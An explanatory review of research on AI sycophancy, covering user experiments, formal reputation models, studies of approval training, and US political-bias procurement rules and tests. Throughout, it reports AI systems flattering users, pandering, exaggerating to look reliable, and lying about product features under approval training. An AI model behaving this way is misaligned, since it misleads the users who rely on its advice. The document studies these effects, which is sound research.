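People may trust an agreeable adviser without becoming more extreme. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included dividing money between a savings account and the stock market, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions on their own, some after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, and some after talking to a more sycophantic version.

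The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. Even so, it reduced the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. When a question had a correct answer, people who consulted the chatbot also made smaller errors.

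Contrary to this result, 82% of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

The extra sycophancy still removed almost all the benefit of the advice. The more sycophantic version raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, and the gap after talking to it was about the same as with no chatbot. The balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than agreement or flattery did, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts change attitudes.

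Participants also rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later conversation, although that difference could be due to chance. These effects are tiny, but they are consistent with Naveed and Fain's ratings. Users seem to like an assistant better when it stops contradicting them, but they gain little or nothing from more agreement than current products already offer.

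Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but sycophancy had not increased since 2024. They suggest companies may already be supplying about as much sycophancy as users want. If so, it should not grow without limit, but users may still prefer more of it than is good for their decisions.

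### Do users allow for sycophancy?

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect chatbots to side with them, and they correct for it. Suppose Maria and Tom are each deciding how much of $100 to invest. Maria leans toward $70 and Tom toward $30. The chatbot has evidence that points to $50, but it shifts its advice $10 toward each user's view, so it suggests $60 to Maria and $40 to Tom. Each of them then averages their own view with what they think the chatbot's evidence shows.

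| | Maria invests | Tom invests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | $70 | $30 | $40 |
| Advice shifted by $10, and they allow for it | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Advice shifted by $10, and they take it at face value | $65 | $35 | $30 |
| Advice shifted by $25, and they allow for only $10 | $67.50 | $32.50 | $35 |

If Maria and Tom know how far the chatbot shifts its advice, they can undo the shift, whatever its size. They are worse off if they underestimate it. This would explain why extra sycophancy weakened the effect of the advice in the experiment. It would also explain why the ordinary chatbot did more to bring people closer together if they used AI at least weekly, since those people would know better what to expect.

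But the table also shows that the gap can shrink even if nobody allows for sycophancy, as long as the advice is more moderate than the user's own view. Frequent AI users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have moved more simply because they listened more. The experiment shows that people learned something from slanted advice, but it doesn't show that they recognized the slant.

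Batista and Griffiths analyse a user who doesn't account for a chatbot's tendency to agree with her. Their experiment adapts a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Suppose a user is deciding between this rule and a narrower one, "even numbers that go up by two", and that ten times as many sequences fit the broader rule. She tells the chatbot that she favours the narrower rule, and it offers 8-10-12 as another example.

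If she assumes that the chatbot picked a sequence at random from all those that fit the true rule, this one would be ten times as likely under the narrower rule, so her belief in that rule rises from 50% to 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. But the chatbot chose the examples to fit her guess and would have offered them under either rule, so they aren't evidence for either one. If she understood this, her belief would stay at 50%. She can make this mistake without wanting to be right, because it requires only a false belief about how the chatbot chooses its examples.

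In the experiment, 557 people tried to find a rule over three rounds with a chatbot. Only 5.9% of those who used an ordinary chatbot found it, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. Users of the ordinary chatbot became about 5 points more confident on a 100-point scale, while people who saw random numbers became 57 points less confident. A chatbot told to confirm people's guesses gave much the same results as the ordinary one.

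These participants don't seem to have allowed for how the chatbot chose its examples. They had little reason to, since the chatbot was running a guessing game and they could fairly assume it was meant to help them find the answer. People may be more wary when they ask a chatbot for an opinion.

### Can a user who knows about sycophancy still be fooled?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, show that even a perfectly rational user can become nearly certain of something false. In their model, the user starts with no opinion about a claim and repeatedly tells a chatbot what she thinks. The chatbot has two new pieces of evidence in each round. Sometimes it reports one at random, and sometimes it says whatever, true or false, will best support her latest statement. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations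 of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

If a chatbot is always sycophantic and the user doesn't know that it can be, it will support a false statement half the time, since her first statement is as likely to be wrong as right. Restricting the chatbot to true statements helps but doesn't solve the problem, because it can still choose which truths to mention.

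A user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how often, tries to estimate the rate from its answers and is misled much less often. But when 10–50% of the answers are sycophantic, she is still more likely to become nearly certain of a falsehood than she would be with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, she notices the pattern and stops believing the chatbot. Carefully chosen truths fool her more often than made-up claims do, probably because they are harder to recognise as flattery.

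However, a rational user who understands the chatbot's strategy can only rarely be fooled this badly. Since she starts at even odds, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the wrong answer is at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. This limit doesn't apply to a user who thinks the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues' warning about informed users therefore concerns rare disasters, which still matter when a billion people use chatbots. Their warning is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that advice helps on average.

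Real users who notice sycophancy don't always discount it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users decided its feedback was meaningless once they saw that it would validate any position, while others welcomed the validation. Chandra and colleagues describe two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but still believed what the chatbots had told them. One believed he was trapped in a false universe, and the other believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Thaler's experiments with paid senders showed that people don't reliably discount human flattery either.

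### What would reconcile the findings

The experiments' results on sycophancy conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Rathje and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Conlon and Schwardmann all found that a more sycophantic chatbot leaves people closer to their original position, or further in the same direction, than a less sycophantic one does. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked whether an ordinary chatbot is better than none. By their reading of Rathje and colleagues' results, the ordinary chatbot had no effect on political attitudes. So neither experiment found that ordinary chatbots generally push people to extremes.

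The answer probably also depends on what the assistant can tell the user. Someone estimating a tax bill can learn a lot from a chatbot with accurate information about tax brackets, even if it agrees too readily. In the number puzzle, the only new information was the chatbot's examples, which it chose to fit the user's guess. A personal quarrel may be more like the puzzle, because the assistant has heard only the user's side and has few facts to add.

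The remaining conflict is that Rathje and colleagues' participants thought an agreeable chatbot was unbiased, which would give them no reason to correct for bias, yet Conlon and Schwardmann think their participants did correct for it. People may be more careful with decisions about money than with political arguments, or they may make allowances for a chatbot's politeness without thinking of it as bias. An experimenter could find out by asking users what the same assistant would have told someone with the opposite opinion. Users who think it would have agreed with that person too are allowing for sycophancy, even if they don't call it that, while those who think it would have given the same answer are taking its agreement at face value.

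## What do the reputation models predict for assistants trained on approval?

The reputation models predict that training on approval can make an assistant agree with its users, exaggerate, or avoid true answers that would make it look biased. The result depends on what the people judging it can check and what they suspect. Economists have begun to apply these models to AI directly, but the predictions are still mostly theoretical.

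### How approval shapes an assistant

Companies first train a language model on large amounts of text and then adjust it using people's judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters pick the best of two or more answers to the same message. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices and can score any answer. The company adjusts the assistant until its answers score highly.

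In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. To investigate whether raters' choices could be a cause, they had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, then used the labels to predict which answer raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 for approval, but the model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so raters' approval can't be the only cause.

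Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy, and later research took this into account. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large sets of human choices between two answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid.

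The exceptions matter more for pandering. When users made invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots' answers to their own messages. It was 3.4 points among paid workers playing the user, and −2.3 points among people recruited from five countries for a study of their values. This pattern fits a conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) that training will produce more sycophancy when raters judge answers to their own messages, because they may share the mistake in the message. The three sets also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

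### Who is the adviser, and who is the audience?

The roles in the reputation models are easy to find in an AI assistant's life, but they change hands between training and use:

| Role in the models | During training | Once people use the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The assistant | The assistant, and the company behind it |
| Audience | The rater | The user |
| Prior | What the rater believes about the question | What the user believes, and often reveals in her message |
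| Feedback | The rater finds out whether the answer was right | The user finds out whether the answer was right |
| Reputation | The score the answer earns | The user's trust, and whether she comes back |

A rater may prefer an answer because it seems accurate, seems unbiased or is pleasant to read. The preference model is trained only on her choice, which doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of reputation.

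The match is also imperfect because training scores each answer separately, while a reputation attaches to the source. Morris's adviser accepts a loss now to be believed later, but an assistant in training is rewarded at once. This makes it more like Thaler's senders when he paid them for each message that receivers believed. They became less honest under that scheme, but not measurably so when he paid them for seeming truthful overall. If the same is true of assistants, rewarding them answer by answer may make them less honest than rewarding them for a long record.

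### Where raters can't check the answer

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a news outlet slants its reports more when its audience is less likely to learn the truth. This suggests that approval training should do the most damage on questions where raters know less than the assistant and can't check its answers, though that is an inference from a model of newspapers.

Sharma and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They collected 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user against answers that corrected her. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access, also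 became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

Better information also reduces an outlet's slant, which limits this prediction. In the earlier example without feedback, an outlet whose signal was right 99% of the time, instead of 80%, would hide only about 1% of its contrary evidence. A very knowledgeable assistant should therefore hardly slant, even if nobody checks it. But this assumes that the audience knows how accurate ordinary sources are. Raters who underestimate the assistant will still mark it down for true answers that surprise them.

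Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *RLHS*. They trained small models to advise simulated shoppers, who could see little about the products for themselves. A larger model played the shoppers and chose between pairs of conversations, either immediately or after seeing how the purchase turned out. An adviser trained on the immediate choices earned steadily higher satisfaction ratings while becoming less useful. By the end, following its advice was worse on average than buying nothing. An adviser trained on the choices made after seeing the outcome became more useful as training went on, and a study with human participants also favoured it.

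This supports the prediction about feedback, but the adviser was probably not trying to match what the shopper already believed. It typically lied by telling a shopper who wanted a television with an 8K screen that a cheaper set had one. The shopper hoped to hear this, whether or not she had expected it.

A related experiment shows the difference more clearly. In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers controlled what a small shopping assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. These are the percentages of cases in which it claimed that the product had the feature:

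| What the assistant knew | Before approval training | After approval training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 88% | 98% |
| Nothing either way | 21% | 85% |
| The product lacked the feature | 12% | 68% |

The assistant had become less committed to reporting what it knew. Its claims changed more than its underlying beliefs, which the researchers estimated from its answers to multiple-choice questions. Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory can explain why it misled customers more often when it was uninformed, but not why it misled them in 68% of the cases where it knew the truth. Mullainathan and Shleifer's assumption that audiences enjoy welcome news fits that result better.

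Evidence from human raters is weaker than it once seemed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that people with only a few minutes to judge each answer approved more of a model's wrong answers after it had been trained on human approval. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the original code. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the claim based on it.

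### When looking reliable means exaggerating

In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) consider a company whose assistant may be less reliable than its advertising suggests. The company might announce that the assistant answers 96% of graduate-level mathematics questions correctly, but a user can infer little from this about how well it will handle her taxes. She judges its reliability on taxes partly from the answer it gives her, and the company wants her to think it is as reliable on taxes as on mathematics.

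Suppose a user expects to owe $10,000 in tax and the assistant's evidence points to $20,000. An honest assistant will give an estimate in between, closer to $20,000 the more reliable its evidence is. Cheng and Reshidi measure precision by how far the estimate moves from the user's expectation toward the evidence. A precision of 0.8 gives an estimate of $18,000, and a precision of 0.5 gives $15,000. An estimate further from the user's expectation therefore suggests a more reliable assistant. If the company advertises a precision of 0.8 but its assistant has only 0.5 on tax questions, the assistant can look more reliable by exaggerating its estimate to more than $15,000.

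This reverses Gentzkow and Shapiro's result because the answers take a different form. A poor source contradicts the audience more often than a good one when it can only say L or R, but stays closer to what the audience already thought when it gives an estimate. An assistant might therefore conform on yes-or-no questions and exaggerate on questions about amounts.

The company chooses in advance how the assistant will turn its honest estimate into an answer, and the user knows this policy. Its aim is to keep the loss of reputation as small as possible. That loss has three parts:

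loss = KL(Q, P) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α × (r − t)²] / 2v

The first part applies even if nobody checks. Q is the pattern of the assistant's answers, P is the pattern an assistant of the advertised quality would produce, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between them, which is zero if they are identical. The second part is the penalty for being less reliable. Each answer has a chance α of being checked, E is the average over all answers, and D₀ is the penalty from one check even when the answer is honest. The third part is the penalty for distortion, where t is the honest estimate, r is the assistant's answer, and v is the uncertainty an assistant of the advertised quality would still have about the truth.

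A check hurts an honest but less reliable assistant because its answers tend to land further from the truth. With precisions of 0.5 and 0.8, its remaining uncertainty is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.8), or 2.5 times that of the advertised assistant, so

D₀ = ½ × (2.5 − 1 − ln 2.5) ≈ 0.29

This is the average fall in the log odds that the assistant is as good as advertised. A fall of that size would lower a user's confidence from 50% to 43%.

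If the user checks every answer with the same probability, the second part of the loss doesn't depend on what the assistant says, so it doesn't affect the policy. The company then has to balance looking bold against being caught distorting. In the tax example, if the user never checks, the company does best to stretch every departure from her expectations by 26%, so the assistant says about $16,300 instead of $15,000. If she checks every answer, the best stretch is 9%, and the assistant says about $15,500. The company always does best with at least a little exaggeration, because a very small stretch makes the answers look noticeably bolder but barely reduces their accuracy.

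A user may be more likely to check an answer that surprises her than one she expected. Answers close to her expectations are then less likely to face a damaging check, so the company has a reason to pull answers toward what she already thinks. Cheng and Reshidi prove that if she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often, the best policy is sycophantic for at least some answers. With precisions of 0.5 and 0.8, this holds if she checks nearly every answer that differs from her expectations but fewer than about 19% of those that match them.

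In one example, the advertised precision is 0.97 and the actual precision is 0.3. The user never checks an answer that exactly matches her view, and she checks very surprising ones a quarter of the time. The assistant then shades about 85% of its answers toward her view and exaggerates the rest. If she checked a quarter of all answers regardless of content, it would exaggerate all of them.

More checking is therefore not always better. Gentzkow and Shapiro's outlet becomes honest once enough of its audience learns the truth, but no pattern of checking makes Cheng and Reshidi's assistant completely honest. Their model also predicts that sycophancy will be worst on topics where the assistant's knowledge falls between two extremes. Sycophancy fades when the assistant is almost as good as advertised, because a check then reveals little. It also fades when the assistant knows very little, because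 its honest answers would stay so close to the user's view that they would reveal its ignorance.

These are predictions rather than findings, from a model that takes users' checking habits as given and assumes the company cares only about seeming reliable. A company that also lost customers when its answers were less useful would have more reason to be honest.

### Choosing between two chatbots

In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) are more optimistic about comparing answers side by side. In their model, one chatbot knows the answer to a question and the other knows nothing. An evaluator with a rough idea of the answer reads both replies and tries to pick the informed chatbot. Each chatbot earns a reward if she picks it.

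Suppose the answer is equally likely to be any number from −100 to 100, and the evaluator's rough estimate is never off by more than 50. If the informed chatbot tells the truth and only one reply is within 50 of her estimate, that reply must be the informed chatbot's. If both replies are within 50, and the uninformed chatbot is equally likely to guess any number in the full range, she can't tell which reply came from which chatbot.

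She might toss a coin in such cases, but that would reward the uninformed chatbot for playing safe. Her estimate is more likely to be within 50 of an answer in the middle of the range than of one at the end:

| Uninformed chatbot's answer | Chance that it looks plausible | Chance of being picked if she tosses a coin | Chance of being picked if she favours extreme answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 21% |
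| 50 | 44% | 22% | 21% |
| 100 | 25% | 12.5% | 21% |

With a coin toss, the uninformed chatbot does best by always answering 0. This is pandering, because it gives the answer the evaluator is most likely to accept.

She can remove the incentive to favour the middle by leaning toward the more extreme answer when both are plausible. In this example, the uninformed chatbot should win 42% of ties when it says 0 and 83% when it says 100. Every answer then gives it the same 21% chance of being picked. The informed chatbot does best by telling the truth, because the truth always looks plausible to her and a false answer might not. She picks the informed chatbot 79% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that she could not do better by committing to another rule in advance or by staging a longer debate.

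She loses nothing by following the rule, since she applies it only when she thinks the chatbots are equally likely to be informed. But the rule works only if the reward depends on which answer she picks. If she rated each answer's credibility instead, two equally credible answers would earn the same reward, and the uninformed chatbot would again give the safe answer.

Real raters don't seem to follow the rule, which requires them, when in doubt, to favor the answer they were less likely to find plausible. That will often be the less agreeable one. In the three sets of choices that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, raters either slightly favored the more agreeable answer or showed almost no preference. Those averages include cases where the rater had good reasons for her choice, so they don't show what raters do in true ties. But they give no sign of the preference for less agreeable answers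 that the theory needs.

Some pandering also returns if the chatbots start with unequal reputations. If the evaluator in the example thinks one chatbot is 75% likely to be the informed one, that chatbot can stay between −33 and 33 whenever it is uninformed, while the less trusted one still has to guess across the whole range. So when a well-regarded assistant makes up answers, they should be safer than those a less trusted one makes up. Researchers could test this by varying what users believe about the same assistant.

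The theory also assumes that the two answers come from separate chatbots, only one of which is informed. But in training, a company may compare two answers from the same model. If that model is uninformed, both answers are guesses, and the evaluator rewards a guess whichever one they pick.

### An assistant suspected of a political lean

Unlike those two theories, Morris's model includes the suspicion that an adviser is biased, and it suggests a different problem for an assistant that many people think leans to one side. Such an assistant would have a reason to avoid true answers that seem to favor that side, even when talking to someone with no opinion on the question. This is also an inference, since Morris was writing about human advisers.

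Suppose users think there is a 70% chance that an assistant is unbiased and a 30% chance that it always gives the left-wing answer. They have no view on the question they ask, and an unbiased assistant is right 95% of the time. If the assistant gives the left-wing answer and nobody checks it, their estimate of the chance that it is unbiased falls to 54%. If they check and find that the answer was right, their estimate recovers only to 69%, so a correct answer doesn't fully restore the assistant's reputation, as with Morris's social scientist.

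In the earlier example, Morris's good adviser lied only if later advice mattered far more than the present answer. That may be rare for a consultant, but an assistant's reputation affects an enormous number of later conversations, which together matter far more than any single answer. Assistants also face a penalty for looking biased, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about ChatGPT showed. Companies that publish tests of political bias have another reason to care how each answer looks.

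There is little direct evidence that assistants behave this way. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues found that when five models avoided firm statements on political topics, they most often used vague phrases such as "many experts say". This is consistent with an adviser who finds the middle safe. But developers may have told the models to be neutral, and vagueness may be appropriate when a question has no settled answer.

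Researchers could distinguish Morris's motive from ordinary sycophancy by looking at users who share the assistant's suspected lean. A sycophantic assistant would give a left-wing user more left-wing answers. An assistant that avoids looking left-wing would withhold true left-wing answers even from her, unless it had learned that she didn't suspect it. With a right-wing user, both tendencies lead to the same answers, so researchers couldn't use those conversations to tell them apart.

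### Pandering without a motive

The advisers in all these models choose their reports to get something they want, but an assistant may have no such aim. *Pander Score* (2026) avoids this issue because it defines pandering by behaviour, so an assistant can pander without caring what anyone thinks of it. It panders if its support for a factual claim changes with the view the user appears to hold, by more than any new evidence she has given justifies.

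Shapira and colleagues show how training could produce the behaviour without a motive. In their idealised version of the process, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by

e^(β × reward)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here β measures how strongly the company trains the model to earn a high reward. Suppose that a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and that agreeing answers always score one point higher than corrections. With β = 1, it will agree 40% of the time after training, and with β = 2, 65% of the time. Nothing in this calculation refers to the model's goals. If it had never agreed with the mistake to begin with, training would have had nothing to amplify.

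The same calculation shows that approval training can reduce sycophancy if corrections score higher than agreement. To see which usually scores higher, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had publicly available preference models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

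The reputation models explain why raters might give agreement a higher score. A rater who can't check an answer may reasonably take disagreement with her own view as a sign of error, and training then rewards the assistant for agreeing. But the models' equilibrium results are less certain to apply to assistants, because they assume that advisers adjust their reports until they can't do any better and that audiences understand how advisers behave. Training may stop well before that point, and users may not know how it has changed the assistant's behavior.

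The assistant also can't decide case by case when to pander, whereas a newspaper may slant its war reporting and still print an honest weather forecast. What a model learns on one subject can spread to others. The small models in *RLHS* were trained only on shopping conversations, but the ones trained on immediate approval also became less truthful on a general test of common misconceptions.

The approval can also come from an AI judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that sound desirable, such as empathy and social harmony, but that seemed likely to make such a judge favour sycophancy. A small model trained by judges that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained by judges that played them down. Because the researchers chose the values to produce this effect, the result shows that it is possible but not that it is typical.

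### One policy, and a different answer for everyone

A company settles how its assistant will answer before any particular user asks a question, but that may not be enough to make the answers honest. Gentzkow and Shapiro's outlet can't commit itself to honesty, whereas Cheng and Reshidi's company commits itself publicly and still distorts its answers. The two results differ mainly in what the firms gain from honesty. Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers pay more for news they know to be honest, but Cheng and Reshidi's company gets no direct benefit from being useful.

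Real companies also can't commit to a policy as firmly as the company in that model. Users can read a company's description of how its assistant should behave, but they can't directly see what the assistant learned in training, and the company can replace the model at any time. If users can't tell an honest policy from a slanted one, honesty earns no extra trust, and the company is in the same position as the newspaper.

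In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a mixed readership can keep a news outlet honest, but an assistant with equally mixed users can still agree with each of them privately, which no newspaper could do.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured part of this effect in 14 models. Placing a profile of the user directly before her question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with someone else also raised it, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it. Some of the increase may therefore be a general response to personal conversation rather than an inference about what this user believes.

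## Can tests and training make an assistant unbiased and not just apparently so?

Tests and training can make an assistant treat opposing political sides more alike, but the best-known tests of political bias don't check whether the assistant's answers are true. An assistant could do well on them by becoming vaguer. Companies now have a commercial reason to do well on these tests, because the US government has made neutrality a condition of buying their models.

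### What the US government asks for

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If an agency ends a contract because a vendor won't comply, the vendor pays for removing the model.

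The two principles can conflict when a true answer sounds like the ideology the buyer suspects. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI includes, so a company might worry about how an agency would react to an accurate summary of research on discrimination. Morris's adviser is in a similar position, with an audience that wants the truth but already suspects a particular bias. Some of the public shares this suspicion. Among participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party.

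The order also lets vendors comply by disclosing the political judgements they have built in, for example by showing the agency the model's standing instructions. Shapiro recommended something similar for journalists. But a company can disclose only what it knows about, and training may give a model a political bias that nobody intended.

As director of the White House budget office, Vought (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies. They must ask vendors for basic documents about each model and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of political bias tests, such as those that use pairs of opposing prompts. The rules set no minimum score for neutrality or truthfulness and expire in December 2027 unless the budget office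 extends them.

By late 2026, agencies were applying the order differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, put a new contract clause into effect on October 19, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Technology companies had objected to several parts of an earlier draft, including its "unbiased AI principles", as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final version mostly drops that phrase. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can still run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and can stop using a model at any time.

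The Pentagon has kept the original language. In an October 20 memo, it described compliance with the White House directives as mandatory and supplied contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The effect on honesty will depend on what the government tests. If it checks more closely for ideology than for errors, a vendor's safest course is to offer a model that says less.

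### What the tests measure

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes similar requests from opposing political perspectives, such as Democratic and Republican views of healthcare. An AI grader checks whether the two answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported by evidence. It separately records refusals and how often the model acknowledges the other side. Fortune (2025) linked the test's release to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

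Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, later ran the test on newer models. These are the scores for even-handedness:

| Developer | Anthropic's results, November 2025 | Phan and colleagues' results, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 53% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 90% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
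| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 90% (GPT-5.5) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | not reported |
| DeepSeek | not reported | 82% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

The lower scores in 2026 don't necessarily mean the models got worse. Anthropic found that a model's standing instructions can change its score appreciably, and the two teams may have set the models up differently.

This test measures equal treatment, not accuracy, and its graders can mistake an answer that only appears neutral for one that is. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, when tried as a grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

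Anthropic says it wants Claude to be unbiased and to be seen as fair. It has trained its models to answer so that nobody could identify them as conservative or liberal, which is close to what Morris's adviser wants. If the evidence supports a conclusion that mostly liberals or mostly conservatives accept, stating it plainly goes against this training. Anthropic also tells Claude to stay accurate on every topic, which should limit the damage, but the paired prompts can't show whether it does.

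OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test, which asks a model roughly 500 questions with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing to engage. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that OpenAI found GPT-5 less biased by this measure than any of its earlier models. The test mostly measures how neutral a single answer appears, though the penalty for amplifying the user's view also discourages sycophancy. Phan and colleagues point out that it doesn't compare how helpful a model is with opposing requests.

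Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured only how biased models appear in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). They asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and users thought them less slanted. Republicans also became slightly more interested in using the models.

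This is useful evidence about what a company has to do to look unbiased, but it can't show whether the original answers were wrong. Even if a model's answers had correctly stated that the evidence favoured one side, making them ambivalent could have improved its rating.

### How a balanced answer can mislead

Suppose researchers have done ten equally good studies of whether speed cameras save lives. Eight found that they do and two found that they don't. One user asks an assistant for the case in favour of cameras and another asks for the case against. The assistant gives both the same answer, which describes two studies on each side and concludes that the evidence is mixed.

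The assistant has treated the two users identically, acknowledged both sides and refused nobody. Every study it described is real, so checking its statements one by one wouldn't reveal a problem either. But a reader who began with no opinion, and took the four studies as typical of the research, would still think the chances were 50–50. If each study independently has a 70% chance of reaching the right conclusion, the full set of ten gives odds of

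(0.7 / 0.3)⁸⁻² ≈ 161 to 1

in favour of cameras, or a probability of more than 99%.

A more honest assistant might do worse on a paired test. If it gave the first user eight supporting studies and told the second that only two supported his case, a grader checking for equally strong evidence on both sides could mark it down. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but that guideline would not justify the 50–50 answer here. A grader can apply it only if it has information about what the research found.

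### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, are concerned with bias that users can't easily see in a single answer. GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when they asked it to criticise Christianity. When they made the same request about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead. Someone who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

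They identify 38 techniques of covert bias and sort them into seven categories:

- choosing which information to include
- framing and emphasis
- loaded wording
- assigning credit and blame
- choosing and describing sources
- deflecting arguments
- demanding stronger proof from one side

False balance, which they list among the techniques for choosing and describing sources, is harder to detect by comparing answers than most of the others. It misleads people even when the model applies it equally to every subject, whereas loaded wording favours a side only if the model uses it unevenly.

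The main test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or MSNBC and Fox News. The model is asked to argue that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong. "Sentiment consistency" measures whether its rhetoric is similar for both subjects, and "helpfulness consistency" measures whether it gives each request a substantial answer. A model that hedges everything can do well on sentiment but not on helpfulness, while one that eagerly argues whatever the user wants can have the opposite result.

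The training rewards both. For some prompts, the model earns more for a direct and thoughtful answer. For the others, an AI judge compares its answer with a left-leaning one and a right-leaning one that another model wrote in advance. The reward is then

reward = balance × helpfulness

where balance is highest midway between the two prepared answers. Because the reward is the product of the two scores, a perfectly balanced answer that sits on the fence earns the model little.

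Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 1,000 prompts and used a different AI judge to evaluate it:

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
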